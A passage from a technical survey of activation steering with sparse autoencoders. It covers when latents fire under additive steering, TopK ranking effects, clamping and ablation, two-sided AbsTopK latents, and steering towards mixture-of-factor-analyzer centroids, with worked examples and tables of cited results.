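It therefore changes at a constant rate, the alignment score w_i·d_i. Suppose the latent is silent on x and its alignment score is positive. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, it starts to fire once α exceeds

α_cross = (θ_i − u_i(x)) / (w_i·d_i)

For example, a latent with pre-activation −4, threshold 2 and alignment score 0.8 starts to fire at α = (2 − (−4))/0.8 = 7.5. At that point its firing strength jumps from 0 to 2, then rises by 0.8 for each further unit of α. It keeps firing as α grows, because a straight line crosses a flat boundary only once.

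If a latent's alignment score is negative, adding its decoder vector pushes the activation away from the latent's firing region. If the score is zero, the activation moves parallel to the boundary and the latent's pre-activation stays the same. Brzozowski and Chung's second group of latents, with scores near zero, is close to this case. With a score of 0.02, the latent in the example would need α = 300 to fire. Steering with such a latent may change what the model writes long before the latent fires, if it ever does.

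The crossing coefficient varies from token to token because u_i(x) does. The formula is still exact at each token of a fixed text, since an edit at one layer doesn't change the activations at that layer for other tokens. To find the coefficient that makes the latent fire on 90% of tokens, we can replace u_i(x) in the formula with the pre-activation that 90% of tokens exceed.

A given α makes a larger relative change when the activations are shorter. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average activation lengths of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they steered. They scaled their decoder vectors to length one and tried coefficients up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A coefficient of 10 therefore adds a vector about 29% as long as the average activation in the Llama model, but only about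 0.6% as long in the Qwen model.

### Firing and behaviour have different thresholds

The crossing coefficient tells us when the SAE registers the change, but not when the language model's behaviour changes. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured a behavioural counterpart, the smallest coefficient that raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. In Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, 88 of the 100 latents they tested reached this mark within the range they tried, with a median coefficient of 3. (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the same layer with coefficients in the hundreds, so the two studies may not scale their vectors in the same way.)

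Nothing requires the two coefficients to coincide. If someone raised θ_i after training, the crossing coefficient would rise, but adding αd_i would affect the model's text exactly as before. A close match between the two coefficients across many latents would be evidence that the threshold is near a level at which the model's text changes.

### What happens to the other latents

Adding αd_i also shifts the pre-activation u_j(x) of every other latent j by α(w_j·d_i). A positive shift may switch latent j on, and a negative shift may switch it off. The crossing formula gives the coefficient at which this happens, α = (θ_j − u_j(x)) / (w_j·d_i).

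Khan and colleagues estimate the shift differently, as α times the cosine between the two decoder vectors. That is exact only if latent j's encoder vector equals its unit-length decoder vector. In the two-vector example of the previous section, the decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.6, but w_2·d_1 is zero, so adding any amount of d_1 leaves latent 2's firing strength unchanged. The cosine still measures how far the edit moves the activation along d_2, which may matter to later layers.

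We can estimate the side effects of chance overlap alone by assuming that the encoder vectors have length one and point in random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions. At α = 100, a typical latent shifts by about 2, and the largest shift among 64,000 latents is about 9. Only latents already within that distance of their thresholds switch on or off. Trained vectors overlap more than random ones, so real shifts can be considerably larger.

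At extreme coefficients, the original text no longer affects which latents fire. If the autoencoder uses thresholds, the latents that fire are then exactly those with a positive w_j·d_i. If positive and negative products were equally common, about 32,000 of 64,000 latents would fire, compared with tens or hundreds on an ordinary token.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested how easily such interference switches latents off. They added a random combination of up to 2,000 decoder vectors, scaled to the length of the original activation, to the activation at a noun. They then counted how many of the noun's latents stopped firing. In the Gemma 3 models, combinations with positive coefficients switched off a considerable share, mainly in early and middle layers, while negative and mixed coefficients had little effect. In GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B,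 all three kinds of combination switched off many latents. These edits were much less specific than steering with one vector, so the rates don't apply to ordinary steering.

Adding ordinary words to a text can also stop latents from firing. When Bolik and colleagues put adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically 20–60% of the latents that fired on the bare noun stopped firing. They conclude that interference may contribute to this loss but can't explain it, because the pattern across layers and models differs from that of the artificial edits. So when a latent stops firing during steering, the activation isn't necessarily damaged.

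The shifts also spread to later layers, where they are no longer exactly linear in α. For a small α, the change in a later latent is approximately α times the dot product of d_i with that latent's gradient, which measures how sensitive the latent is to each coordinate of x. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added 300 decoder vectors one at a time in each of four models, with α = 1, and counted the later latents that changed by more than 0.05. In GPT-2 small, decoder vectors with many close neighbours tended to change more later latents, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was the size of the decoder vector's direct effect on the output logits, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. Overlap between decoder vectors therefore does not reliably predict side effects in every model.

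### TopK: a latent can enter its region and leave again

Under TopK, a rising pre-activation is not enough, because the pre-activations of other latents may rise faster. Each pre-activation is u_j(x) + α(w_j·d_i), and at large α the second term decides the ranking. Leaving ties aside, latent i keeps firing as α grows without limit if and only if

- w_i·d_i is positive, and
- w_i·d_i is among the k largest of the products w_j·d_i.

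The earlier TopK example with two wedges shows what happens when the second condition fails. Its encoder vectors are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), with k = 2. If latent 1's decoder vector is (1, 0), its dot products with the three encoder vectors are 1, 2 and 2, so latent 1 ranks last. The table follows an activation that starts at (−1, 2).

| α | Activation | u_1 | u_2 | u_3 | Latents that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
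| 0 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 0 | −4 | none |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (3, 2) | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 and 3 |

Latent 1 fires only for α between 1 and 3. Its pre-activation is not positive when α is below 1, and latent 3 outranks it when α is above 3. Raising α past 3 to make latent 1 fire more strongly would therefore switch it off.

The condition can be checked for a trained SAE with one dot product per latent, without running the model on any text. Every latent would meet it if each encoder vector equalled its decoder vector and all had length one. Latent i can fail if other latents have much longer encoder vectors that partly align with d_i. Bolik and colleagues point out that TopK also makes some side effects unavoidable, because new latents can start to fire only if others stop.

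### Two ways into the halfspace

The shortest way into a latent's halfspace is along its encoder vector w_i, not its decoder vector, because the boundary is perpendicular to w_i. The distance is (θ_i − u_i(x))/‖w_i‖. In the two-vector example, the decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder vectors are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Suppose latent 1 has a threshold of 0.5 and the activation is x = 3d_2, where latent 1 has pre-activation 0 and latent 2 has 3. The table compares moving a distance t in each direction.

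| Direction of the move | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Distance to the boundary | Latent 2 at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector, (1, 0) | t | 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Encoder vector scaled to length one, (0.8, −0.6) | 1.25t | 3 − 0.75t | 0.4 | 2.7 |

The encoder route is shorter because it also removes some of feature 2. The decoder route is cleaner because it leaves feature 2 unchanged, but its length is the encoder route's length divided by the cosine between the encoder and decoder vectors. Liu and Deng report an average cosine of 0.8 for most layers of Gemma-2-9B, which makes the decoder route 25% longer. At a cosine of 0.55, it is 82% longer.

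In absorption, the difference between the encoder and decoder directions affects meaning. In the earlier example, the general latent for "starts with s" has encoder vector p − q and decoder vector p, and it does not fire on "short", whose activation is p + q. Adding one unit of p raises the latent's pre-activation to 1 and leaves q, the component that identifies the word, intact. Moving 0.71 units along p − q gives the same pre-activation but removes half of q.

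Another option is the shortest edit that makes latent i fire while leaving the latents already firing unchanged. Its direction is found by removing from w_i its components along those latents' encoder vectors. In the two-vector example, this again gives the direction of d_1. In a real SAE, different latents fire on different tokens, so this direction would vary from token to token, while the decoder vector stays the same. All these comparisons use the SAE's scores to judge which edit is cleaner, and the language model's later layers may respond to the activation differently.

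### Entering the halfspace without reaching real activations

An edit can push an activation so far into a latent's halfspace that it goes beyond where real activations lie. In the two-vector example, if real texts never contain more than 5 units of feature 1, then α = 50 makes the latent fire more strongly than any real text could. Methods that give a feature a bounded region provide a natural stopping point for the edit, but a halfspace doesn't because it extends forever.

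Even an edit of the right size can produce an unnatural combination of features. Texts about the Golden Gate Bridge usually activate other features too, such as those for place names and travel. Adding the bridge latent's decoder vector to an activation from a soup recipe makes the latent fire without adding those other features, and the rest of the activation still comes from the recipe.

A latent's label can fail to describe how a model behaves deep inside the latent's halfspace. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with a latent whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a coefficient of 500, it answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, it gave no disclaimers at all, even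 though the latent's label named them. Whether the latent itself fired more strongly as the coefficient rose depends on its alignment score.

Adding a vector of length α at right angles to an activation of length r multiplies the activation's length by √(1 + α²/r²), and the cosine between the old and new activations is 1 divided by that factor. With α = 1,000 and r = 840, the average activation length at the tokens Qwen3-1.7B generates, the factor is 1.55 and the cosine is 0.64. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured about 1.5 and 0.64 for a coefficient of −1,000.

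The damage does not depend on distance alone, however. Subtracting three decoder vectors together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, while random vectors that caused matching changes in length and angle did so in 6 of 2,400.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. A model can receive only finitely many prompts of limited length, so the activations they produce are isolated points, and a shifted activation almost certainly lands between them. This holds whether α is tiny or huge, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones. They also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three models, and even the best candidates produced activations far from the steered ones.

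*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that real activations lie near a curved surface and that the model's output becomes less reliable as steering moves away from it. Steering follows a straight line, which can pass near the surface again at another value of the coefficient α, so reliability need not fall steadily with α. These assumptions give a reason to look for a useful range of coefficients instead of the largest one.

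If the weekday circle has radius 1, a straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of its centre, where no weekday lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight paths with paths along a fitted curve, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The straight paths went far from the curve and produced outputs less like the model's natural ones.

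Examples of where a latent fires cannot determine what happens outside the real activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves this as follows. Suppose all observed activations lie in a flat subset of the space, and steering moves partly out of it. We can then add a linear term to the later layers' response that is zero on the subset. This leaves every observation unchanged but lets the effect of steering take any value.

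In the paper's data, almost all of the typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. But each group contained at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary along at most ten directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The share of the edit outside the observed directions therefore reflects the small samples, and it would fall as the number of prompts grew.

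### Clamping and ablation depend on the encoder

Clamping a latent to c adds (c − f_i(x))d_i, and ablating it subtracts f_i(x)d_i. Unlike in additive steering, the size of both edits depends on the encoder. The table gives the pre-activation after each edit for a latent with threshold 2 and alignment score 1.

| Pre-activation before | Firing strength before | After steering, α = 10 | After clamping to 10 | After ablation |
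|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 12.1 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

Clamping gives the chosen value only if the latent was already firing. If it was silent, clamping is the same as steering with α = c, and the result depends on how far below the threshold the pre-activation was. Clamping also changes nearly identical activations by different amounts, because the firing strength jumps at the threshold. With c = 10, activations with pre-activations of 1.9 and 2.1 receive edits of 10 and 7.9 units of the decoder vector. Ablation has the same discontinuity, since it subtracts nothing from the first activation and 2.1 units from the second.

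The last row shows why Duan chose additive steering for measuring side effects. Clamping to 10 weakens a latent that fires at 15 and strengthens one that fires at 5, so the same setting can push in opposite directions on different texts. Jørgensen and Hansen tried clamping values from 100 to 575 and chose the best one for each latent. A high value makes such reversals rarer, but it also makes the edit larger wherever the latent doesn't fire.

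Ablating a latent can leave the activation inside the latent's firing region, because ablation removes only the latent's contribution to the reconstruction, and the encoder may detect more than that. If the latent was firing with pre-activation u and has alignment score s, its pre-activation after ablation is (1 − s)u. With u = 15 and s = 0.8, this is 3, which is still above the threshold of 2, so the latent would fire if we encoded the edited activation again.

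Some papers use "clamping" for an edit that doesn't involve an encoder. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines clamping as removing the activation's component along the steering vector and then adding a fixed multiple of that vector. When vectors overlap, this also removes parts of other features. At x = 3d_2, feature 1 is absent, but the activation has a component of 1.8 along d_1. Setting that component to 0.5 moves the activation from (1.8, 2.4) to (0.5, 2.4) and lowers latent 1's pre-activation from 0 to −1.3. Clamping latent 1 to 0.5 in the SAE adds 0.5d_1 instead, which raises the pre-activation to 0.5.

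### Negative coefficients

A negative α lowers the latent's pre-activation if its alignment score is positive. Once the pre-activation falls to the threshold, the latent stops firing. Making α more negative continues to change the activation vector, but the latent's firing strength stays at zero. The table starts from x = 2d_1 + 3d_2 in the two-vector example, again with a threshold of 0.5 for latent 1.

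| α | Pre-activation of latent 1 | Firing strength | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | −8 | 0 | 8 |

The SAE gives the same description, 3d_2, for every activation in the table with α ≤ −1.5. At α = −2, where ablation would have stopped, that description is correct because steering has removed exactly the amount of feature 1 that was present. At α = −10 the activation contains −8d_1, which no combination of positive strengths for these two latents can represent.

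A zero firing strength can therefore mean that a concept is absent or that the activation points strongly the other way. Bolik and colleagues used pre-activations to separate the two cases for latents that stopped firing when an adjective came before the noun. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer had a pre-activation near zero at the noun, and few were clearly negative. In Mistral-7B, almost all were negative. The same check on a steered activation would show whether an edit has removed a concept or overshot.

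Subtracting a decoder vector can suppress a behaviour. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), a vector was subtracted at every generated token for a latent linked to a reasoning strategy, which made the strategy 30% less frequent and the reasoning 14% shorter. Other results look less like simple removal. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted 200 units of the decoder vector of a latent for AI disclaimers in Gemma-2-2B, a coherent voice that spoke as "we" replaced the disclaimers. Ablating the same latent would help show whether this voice comes from removing the disclaimer component or from reversing it.

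A conditional edit can set a latent to a negative value where it fires and leave texts where it doesn't fire unchanged. Zhu and colleagues use an unlearning test that does this to latents for hazardous biology. The encoder determines which tokens are edited, and the edit goes further than ablation, which sets the latent to zero.

### AbsTopK: latents that fire on both sides

Zhu and colleagues argue that SAEs should keep negative pre-activations. Many concepts have two opposite ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. If a model represents the two ends as d and −d, an ordinary SAE needs two latents, because firing strengths can't be negative.

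They trace this restriction to the penalty behind each activation rule. Suppose a latent has pre-activation u, and its strength z is chosen to minimize ½(z − u)², plus λ if z is not zero. Setting z = u gives a loss of λ, and setting z = 0 gives u²/2, so the latent keeps u if its magnitude exceeds √(2λ). If z can't be negative, only positive values survive, which gives a JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ). Replacing the penalty with a limit of k active latents gives TopK if z still can't be negative. Without that restriction, it gives their AbsTopK, which keeps the k pre-activations of largest magnitude together with their signs.

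With k = 2 and pre-activations of 3, 1.2, 0.4 and −2, TopK keeps 3 and 1.2, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2. If we replaced AbsTopK's ranking with a fixed threshold on absolute value, a latent would fire on two halfspaces that face away from each other, and it would not fire in the band between them. Steering from the negative side would weaken the latent, turn it off inside the band, and then make it fire positively. With the ranking, a latent keeps firing at large steering coefficients of either sign if |w_i·d_i| is among the k largest values of |w_j·d_i| across all latents j.

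In one trained AbsTopK SAE, a latent fires positively on "man" and negatively on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. But the training objective doesn't require the two concepts to be opposites. Two unrelated concepts that rarely occur together could also share a latent, so each sign needs its own label.

Zhu and colleagues tested steering on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a higher score here means safer behaviour. They also measured how much steering reduced general ability, using MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They compared three kinds of SAE with difference-in-means, which gets a steering vector by subtracting average activations on labelled texts. Each cell gives the HarmBench score followed by the MMLU score.

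| Model and layer | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 79.1 / 75.0 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 78.5 / 75.7 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma2-2B, 12 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.5 / 48.8 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma2-2B, 16 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 48.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

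All four methods raised the safety score by 50 points or more, and AbsTopK led the better of the other two SAEs by at most 2.2 points. Its advantage was clearer on MMLU in Gemma, where it lost about 1 point and the other two SAEs lost 3 or more. Difference-in-means scored higher than AbsTopK on safety in three of the four settings, but AbsTopK matched or slightly exceeded it on MMLU.

AbsTopK did best in all eight settings of the spurious correlation removal test. The test uses a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. Latents are then ablated to remove the classifier's reliance on gender, and the score is the fraction of the possible accuracy gain that the ablation achieves. AbsTopK scored between 0.18 and 0.35, 0.03 to 0.07 above JumpReLU, the next best. On several other tests, including unlearning and absorption, the ranking varied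 between models.

These results don't isolate the effect of two-sided latents, because AbsTopK also reconstructed the activations better in most settings, and better reconstruction might improve steering by itself. A more direct test would take two-sided latents with a clear meaning at each end, steer in both directions, and compare the results with steering by the matching pairs of ordinary latents.

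### Why encoding a steering vector misleads

The ban on negative strengths also causes trouble when researchers try to interpret a steering vector v from another source by passing it through an SAE's encoder to see which latents fire. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) explains why this fails. Its main example is a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The vector is the average difference between activations on 340 pairs of prompts, one with a corrigible answer and one without.

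The first problem with encoding v as if it were an activation is the encoder bias. Adding v to an activation changes latent j's pre-activation by w_j·v, but encoding v gives w_j·v + b_j. Since v is much shorter than a real activation, the bias dominates. Mayne and colleagues demonstrated this by encoding a vector of zeros. The same two latents fired most strongly on the zero vector (89.06 and 35.94) and on the steering vector (95.04 and 36.34).

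Making v longer doesn't solve this, because the biases also compensate for a large component that real activations share. For example, the activations of random texts have a strongly negative component along that strongest latent's direction, and the latent's large positive bias brings its average pre-activation back to about zero. Subtracting one activation from another cancels the shared component, so a steering vector made this way lacks it, however long the vector is.

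The second problem is that a steering vector can work partly by reducing features. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without the corrigible answer. The steering vector should lower these latents, but the encoder gives them a strength of zero, as if they were irrelevant.

A negative component along one latent can appear as a positive activation of another. One latent fired strongly on the non-corrigible prompts, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Another latent rarely fired on either kind of prompt, but its cosine with the first is −0.82, so the steering vector pointed towards it. This second latent fired when Mayne and colleagues encoded the steering vector. Someone reading that encoding would conclude that the vector adds a concept that hardly occurs in the prompts it came from.

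They proposed encoding the two activations of each pair separately and then subtracting the firing strengths. The SAE then receives only real activations, and the differences can be negative, but each difference includes the errors of two encodings. For a given SAE and steering vector v, the product w_j·v is the change in latent j's pre-activation, with the correct sign and without the bias, but these products don't break v down into a few decoder vectors.

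*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains an SAE on steering vectors instead of activations, which avoids the mismatch between the two. It uses a BatchTopK SAE with few latents, no decoder bias and no centring of the data, so each reconstruction is a sum of decoder vectors with positive or zero coefficients. Because the coefficients still can't be negative, the SAE needs separate latents for the two directions if some steering vectors add a concept and others remove it.

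## Features defined as bounded regions, and steering towards a centre

Some methods describe a feature as a bounded region, which, unlike a halfspace, has a centre that steering can aim for. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) represent a set of activations as an ellipsoid. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) cover a model's activations with thousands of overlapping regions and steer by moving an activation part of the way to a region's centre.

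### A disc and a halfspace

Suppose a feature is present inside a disc of radius 1 around μ = (3, 0). For comparison, take the halfspace of points whose first coordinate exceeds 2. One edit adds t(1, 0) to the activation. The other moves the activation a fraction α of the way to the disc's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

| Start | Edit | Disc | Halfspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | Add t(1, 0) | never enters | enters at t = 2 and stays |
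| (0, 0.5) | Add t(1, 0) | enters at t ≈ 2.13, leaves at t ≈ 3.87 | enters at t = 2 and stays |
| (0, 2) | Move towards (3, 0) | enters at α ≈ 0.72 | enters at α ≈ 0.67 |
| (0, 0.5) | Move towards (3, 0) | enters at α ≈ 0.67 | enters at α ≈ 0.67 |

Adding t(1, 0) changes only the first coordinate. Starting from (0, 2), the activation never enters the disc, because its second coordinate stays at 2 and the disc reaches no higher than 1. Starting from (0, 0.5), it is inside the disc when (t − 3)² + 0.25 < 1, so t must be within about 0.87 of 3. Membership in the halfspace depends only on the first coordinate, so one coefficient works for both starting points, and any larger one also works.

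The same holds for a ball of radius r and centre μ in any number of dimensions. Let v be a unit vector, a the distance from x to μ measured along v, and p the distance at right angles to v. Then x + tv passes through the ball only if p < r, and it is inside only while t is within √(r² − p²) of a. Interpolation multiplies the distance to μ by 1 − α, so from any starting point outside the ball it enters at α = 1 − r/‖x − μ‖ and stays inside until it reaches μ at α = 1.

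A natural single vector to add is μ − m, which moves the average activation m to the centre μ. Adding it takes an activation x = m + y to μ + y, so each activation keeps its own deviation y and ends up in the ball only if y is shorter than r. Suppose the deviations have length 10 and are perpendicular to μ − m, the ball has radius 5, and μ is 10 away from m. Additive steering then leaves every activation outside the ball, whatever the coefficient. With interpolation, each activation starts 14.1 away from μ and enters the ball at α = 0.65.

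### Whether real activations need different edits

Additive steering is at a disadvantage only if activations start from places that need different edits, and there is some evidence that they do. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, one coefficient suits most activations only if they all have a similar distance to cover. Otherwise it overshoots for some and undershoots for others. But the study attributes unreliable steering mainly to inconsistent directions, since the differences between paired activations often point different ways and partly cancel when averaged.

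*Curveball Steering* (2026) divides the activations that lack a behaviour into clusters and computes a steering vector for each. Many of these vectors differ substantially from the single vector for the whole dataset. The method the paper proposes follows curved paths, and on most datasets it makes larger edits where activations with and without the behaviour are further apart. The exception was a dataset about corrigibility, one of the few on which the method did worse than ordinary steering.

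An edit can also vary in size while keeping a fixed direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) moves only the activations on the wrong side of a linear classifier's boundary, each until its component along the steering vector reaches a target taken from the positive examples. This prevents overshooting but can still miss a bounded region. With a target of 3 in the disc example, (0, 0.5) moves to (3, 0.5), inside the disc, but (0, 2) moves to (3, 2), outside it.

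Interpolation also moves activations along a straight line, which is a weakness when they lie on a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies the activations a model uses to predict numbers with a bell-shaped distribution. Adding the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300 raised the predicted mean from 300 to 500, but the distribution lost its shape and became too wide. Interpolating towards a distant centre could take an activation off the curve in the same way.

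### The mixture of factor analyzers

Shafran and colleagues find their regions with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It treats each activation as a random draw from one of K Gaussian components, which are bell-shaped clouds of points. A draw from component k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the component's centre, or centroid. W_k is a matrix with R columns, called loadings, z holds R random coordinates, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate of x. The cloud therefore stretches along R directions around its centroid, and these directions can differ between components. Rotating the loadings within the subspace they span doesn't change the Gaussian, so an individual loading need not be meaningful even though the subspace is.

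Training adjusts all the components to make the observed activations as probable as possible. There is no sparsity penalty. If N_k(x) is the density of component k at x and π_k is its overall weight, the component's responsibility for x is

R_k(x) = π_k N_k(x) / (π_1 N_1(x) + … + π_K N_K(x))

The responsibilities sum to 1, so they give a soft assignment of x to the components. The model approximates x by the sum of R_k(x)(μ_k + W_k ẑ_k) over all components, where ẑ_k is the best estimate of the coordinates z under component k. An MFA typically describes an activation with one centroid and one offset, where an SAE would use tens or hundreds of latents.

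Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations and R = 10. Some components are narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others cover a broad theme, such as film genres. In Gemma, larger MFAs had mostly narrow components, while in Llama most components remained broad at every size. Neighbouring components often have related meanings, and a concept such as emotions spans several components, much as several SAE latents tile a curve.

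SAEs had lower reconstruction error than the largest MFA at one layer of each model and higher error at the other. This MFA stores 11 vectors per component, or about 350,000 in all, compared with about 65,000 decoder vectors in the Gemma SAEs and 131,000 in the Llama ones.

### A bounded cloud can have an unbounded territory

A Gaussian's density falls towards zero away from its centroid, so the region where it exceeds any fixed positive level is bounded. The region assigned to a component can still be unbounded, because responsibility depends on the component's density relative to the others.

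Take two components on a line, with centroids at 0 and 4, equal weights and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a responsibility of 0.5 at x = 2, 0.98 at x = 3 and practically 1 at x = 100. Its cloud lies mostly between 2 and 6, but its territory is everything above 2, which is a halfspace. More generally, if all components had the same covariance matrix C, the most responsible one would be the one with the largest value of

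(C⁻¹μ_k)·x + ln π_k − ½ μ_k·C⁻¹μ_k

This has the form of a pre-activation, so assigning each activation to the component with the highest responsibility would work like a TopK ranking with k = 1. The region assigned to each component would be a convex polyhedron.

The loadings make the covariances differ, which curves the boundaries and allows some territories to be bounded. If the component at 4 has a standard deviation of 2, the one at 0 is more responsible only between −4.3 and 1.7, and the wider component is more responsible everywhere else. With finitely many components, at least one territory must be unbounded, as with the prototypes in SpaDE. An activation unlike anything in the training data is therefore still assigned to a component, even if it fits none of them. Shafran and colleagues name this as a limitation of the method. A high responsibility after steering therefore does not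 prove that the activation is near real examples.

### What the two interventions change

The first intervention is the interpolation from the disc example, with the centroid μ_k as its target. The second adds an offset within the component's subspace:

x′ = x + W_k v

For a chosen v, this is ordinary additive steering. Shafran and colleagues use different rules for centroids and loadings because a centroid is a location, while loadings describe displacements. In Llama, moving towards the centroid of the film-genre component promoted words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". Adding one of its loadings promoted "detective", "espionage" and "spy".

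Interpolation has a simple effect on SAE latents. Since a pre-activation is a linear function of the activation plus a constant, latent j's pre-activation becomes

(1 − α) u_j(x) + α u_j(μ_k)

If the latent has a fixed threshold and fires at the centroid, the path enters the latent's halfspace at most once and stays there up to α = 1. Entry is guaranteed as long as the centroid lies inside the halfspace, whereas the crossing formula for additive steering guarantees entry only if the alignment score is positive.

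The same formula applies to latents unrelated to the target. A latent with a pre-activation of 10 on the original text and −2 at the centroid falls to 4 at α = 0.5. Interpolation therefore weakens what was specific to the text, including its subject, while adding a decoder vector affects other latents only where the vectors overlap. The same problem arises when combining two concepts. Moving halfway to μ_1 and then halfway to μ_2 gives 0.25x + 0.25μ_1 + 0.5μ_2, so the second edit halves the effect of the first. Adding d_1 and d_2, in either order, leaves both at full strength.

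Steering all the way to the centroid would also produce an unusual activation. In 2,304 dimensions, points with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate lie about 48σ from their average. A real activation is very unlikely to be at the centroid, even though the density is highest there. Shafran and colleagues tried values of α between 0.15 and 0.8, so they never reached the centroid.

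### Locating variables with centroids and offsets

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the regions isolate information that the model uses. They used two tasks from MIB, an interpretability benchmark, in which a method has to find the part of an activation that holds a given variable and change the model's answer by intervening on that part. In RAVEL, the variables are the continent, country and language associated with an entity. In MCQA, the variable is a pointer to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracies in per cent for Gemma-2-2B.

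| Method | Continent | Language | Country | MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 71.7 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 64.9 |
| MFA | 85.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| MFA, centroids only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| DAS (supervised) | 84.2 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 92.0 |

On Llama, the MFA beat the SAE on all four variables by 5 to 11 points, though on MCQA it did worse than the much simpler principal component analysis. DAS, the strongest supervised method, beat the MFA on every variable except continents. The MFAs had an advantage over the SAEs because Shafran and colleagues trained them, with at most 250 components, on the benchmark's own training examples.

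On RAVEL, centroids alone matched the MFA, and so did a single factor analyzer for the whole space, with no division into regions. Continents, countries and languages can therefore be found either from where an activation lies or from its coordinates in one shared subspace. MCQA needed both parts of the model, because centroids alone reached only 39% and the single factor analyzer only 35%.

### Steering towards centroids compared with adding decoder vectors

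The main steering experiment used 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE latents at each of the four layers. For each one, Shafran and colleagues tried 15 coefficients and sampled eight continuations of "I think that" at each coefficient. GPT-4o-mini rated every continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well it expressed the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best coefficient, so it was low if either rating was low. Centroids used interpolation, while SAE latents and difference-in-means, the third method, used additive steering. For SAE latents, the researchers used whichever sign worked better.

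Steering towards centroids roughly doubled the median score on Gemma-2-2B and raised it by about a third on Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 8 of Llama was the exception, and it lowered that model's average gain. Using more components did not consistently improve the score. The gain came from the concept scores, while fluency was slightly lower on average. At layer 18 of Gemma, for instance, fluency was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three MFAs and 1.00 for the SAE.

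Steering with centroids did not outperform prompting or ReFT-r1, which learns a single steering vector from labelled examples. It matched their concept scores only on Gemma, where prompting and ReFT-r1 both produced more fluent text.

The two unsupervised methods also steered towards different concepts. Each centroid or latent was scored against its own description, and the descriptions came from different procedures. A broad theme such as "US city names" may be easier to express in 50 tokens than a narrow SAE label. The difference-in-means results don't show whether this is so, because their target concepts came from the SAE descriptions.

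### How much of the gain comes from interpolating

Centroids and decoder vectors represent different things, and they were also applied with different editing rules. Shafran and colleagues therefore tested each type of vector with each editing rule in a smaller experiment at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, using 100 centroids from the largest MFA and 100 SAE latents. The table gives the mean final scores.

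| Target | Added | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroid | 0.124 | 0.240 |
| SAE decoder vector | 0.195 | 0.177 |

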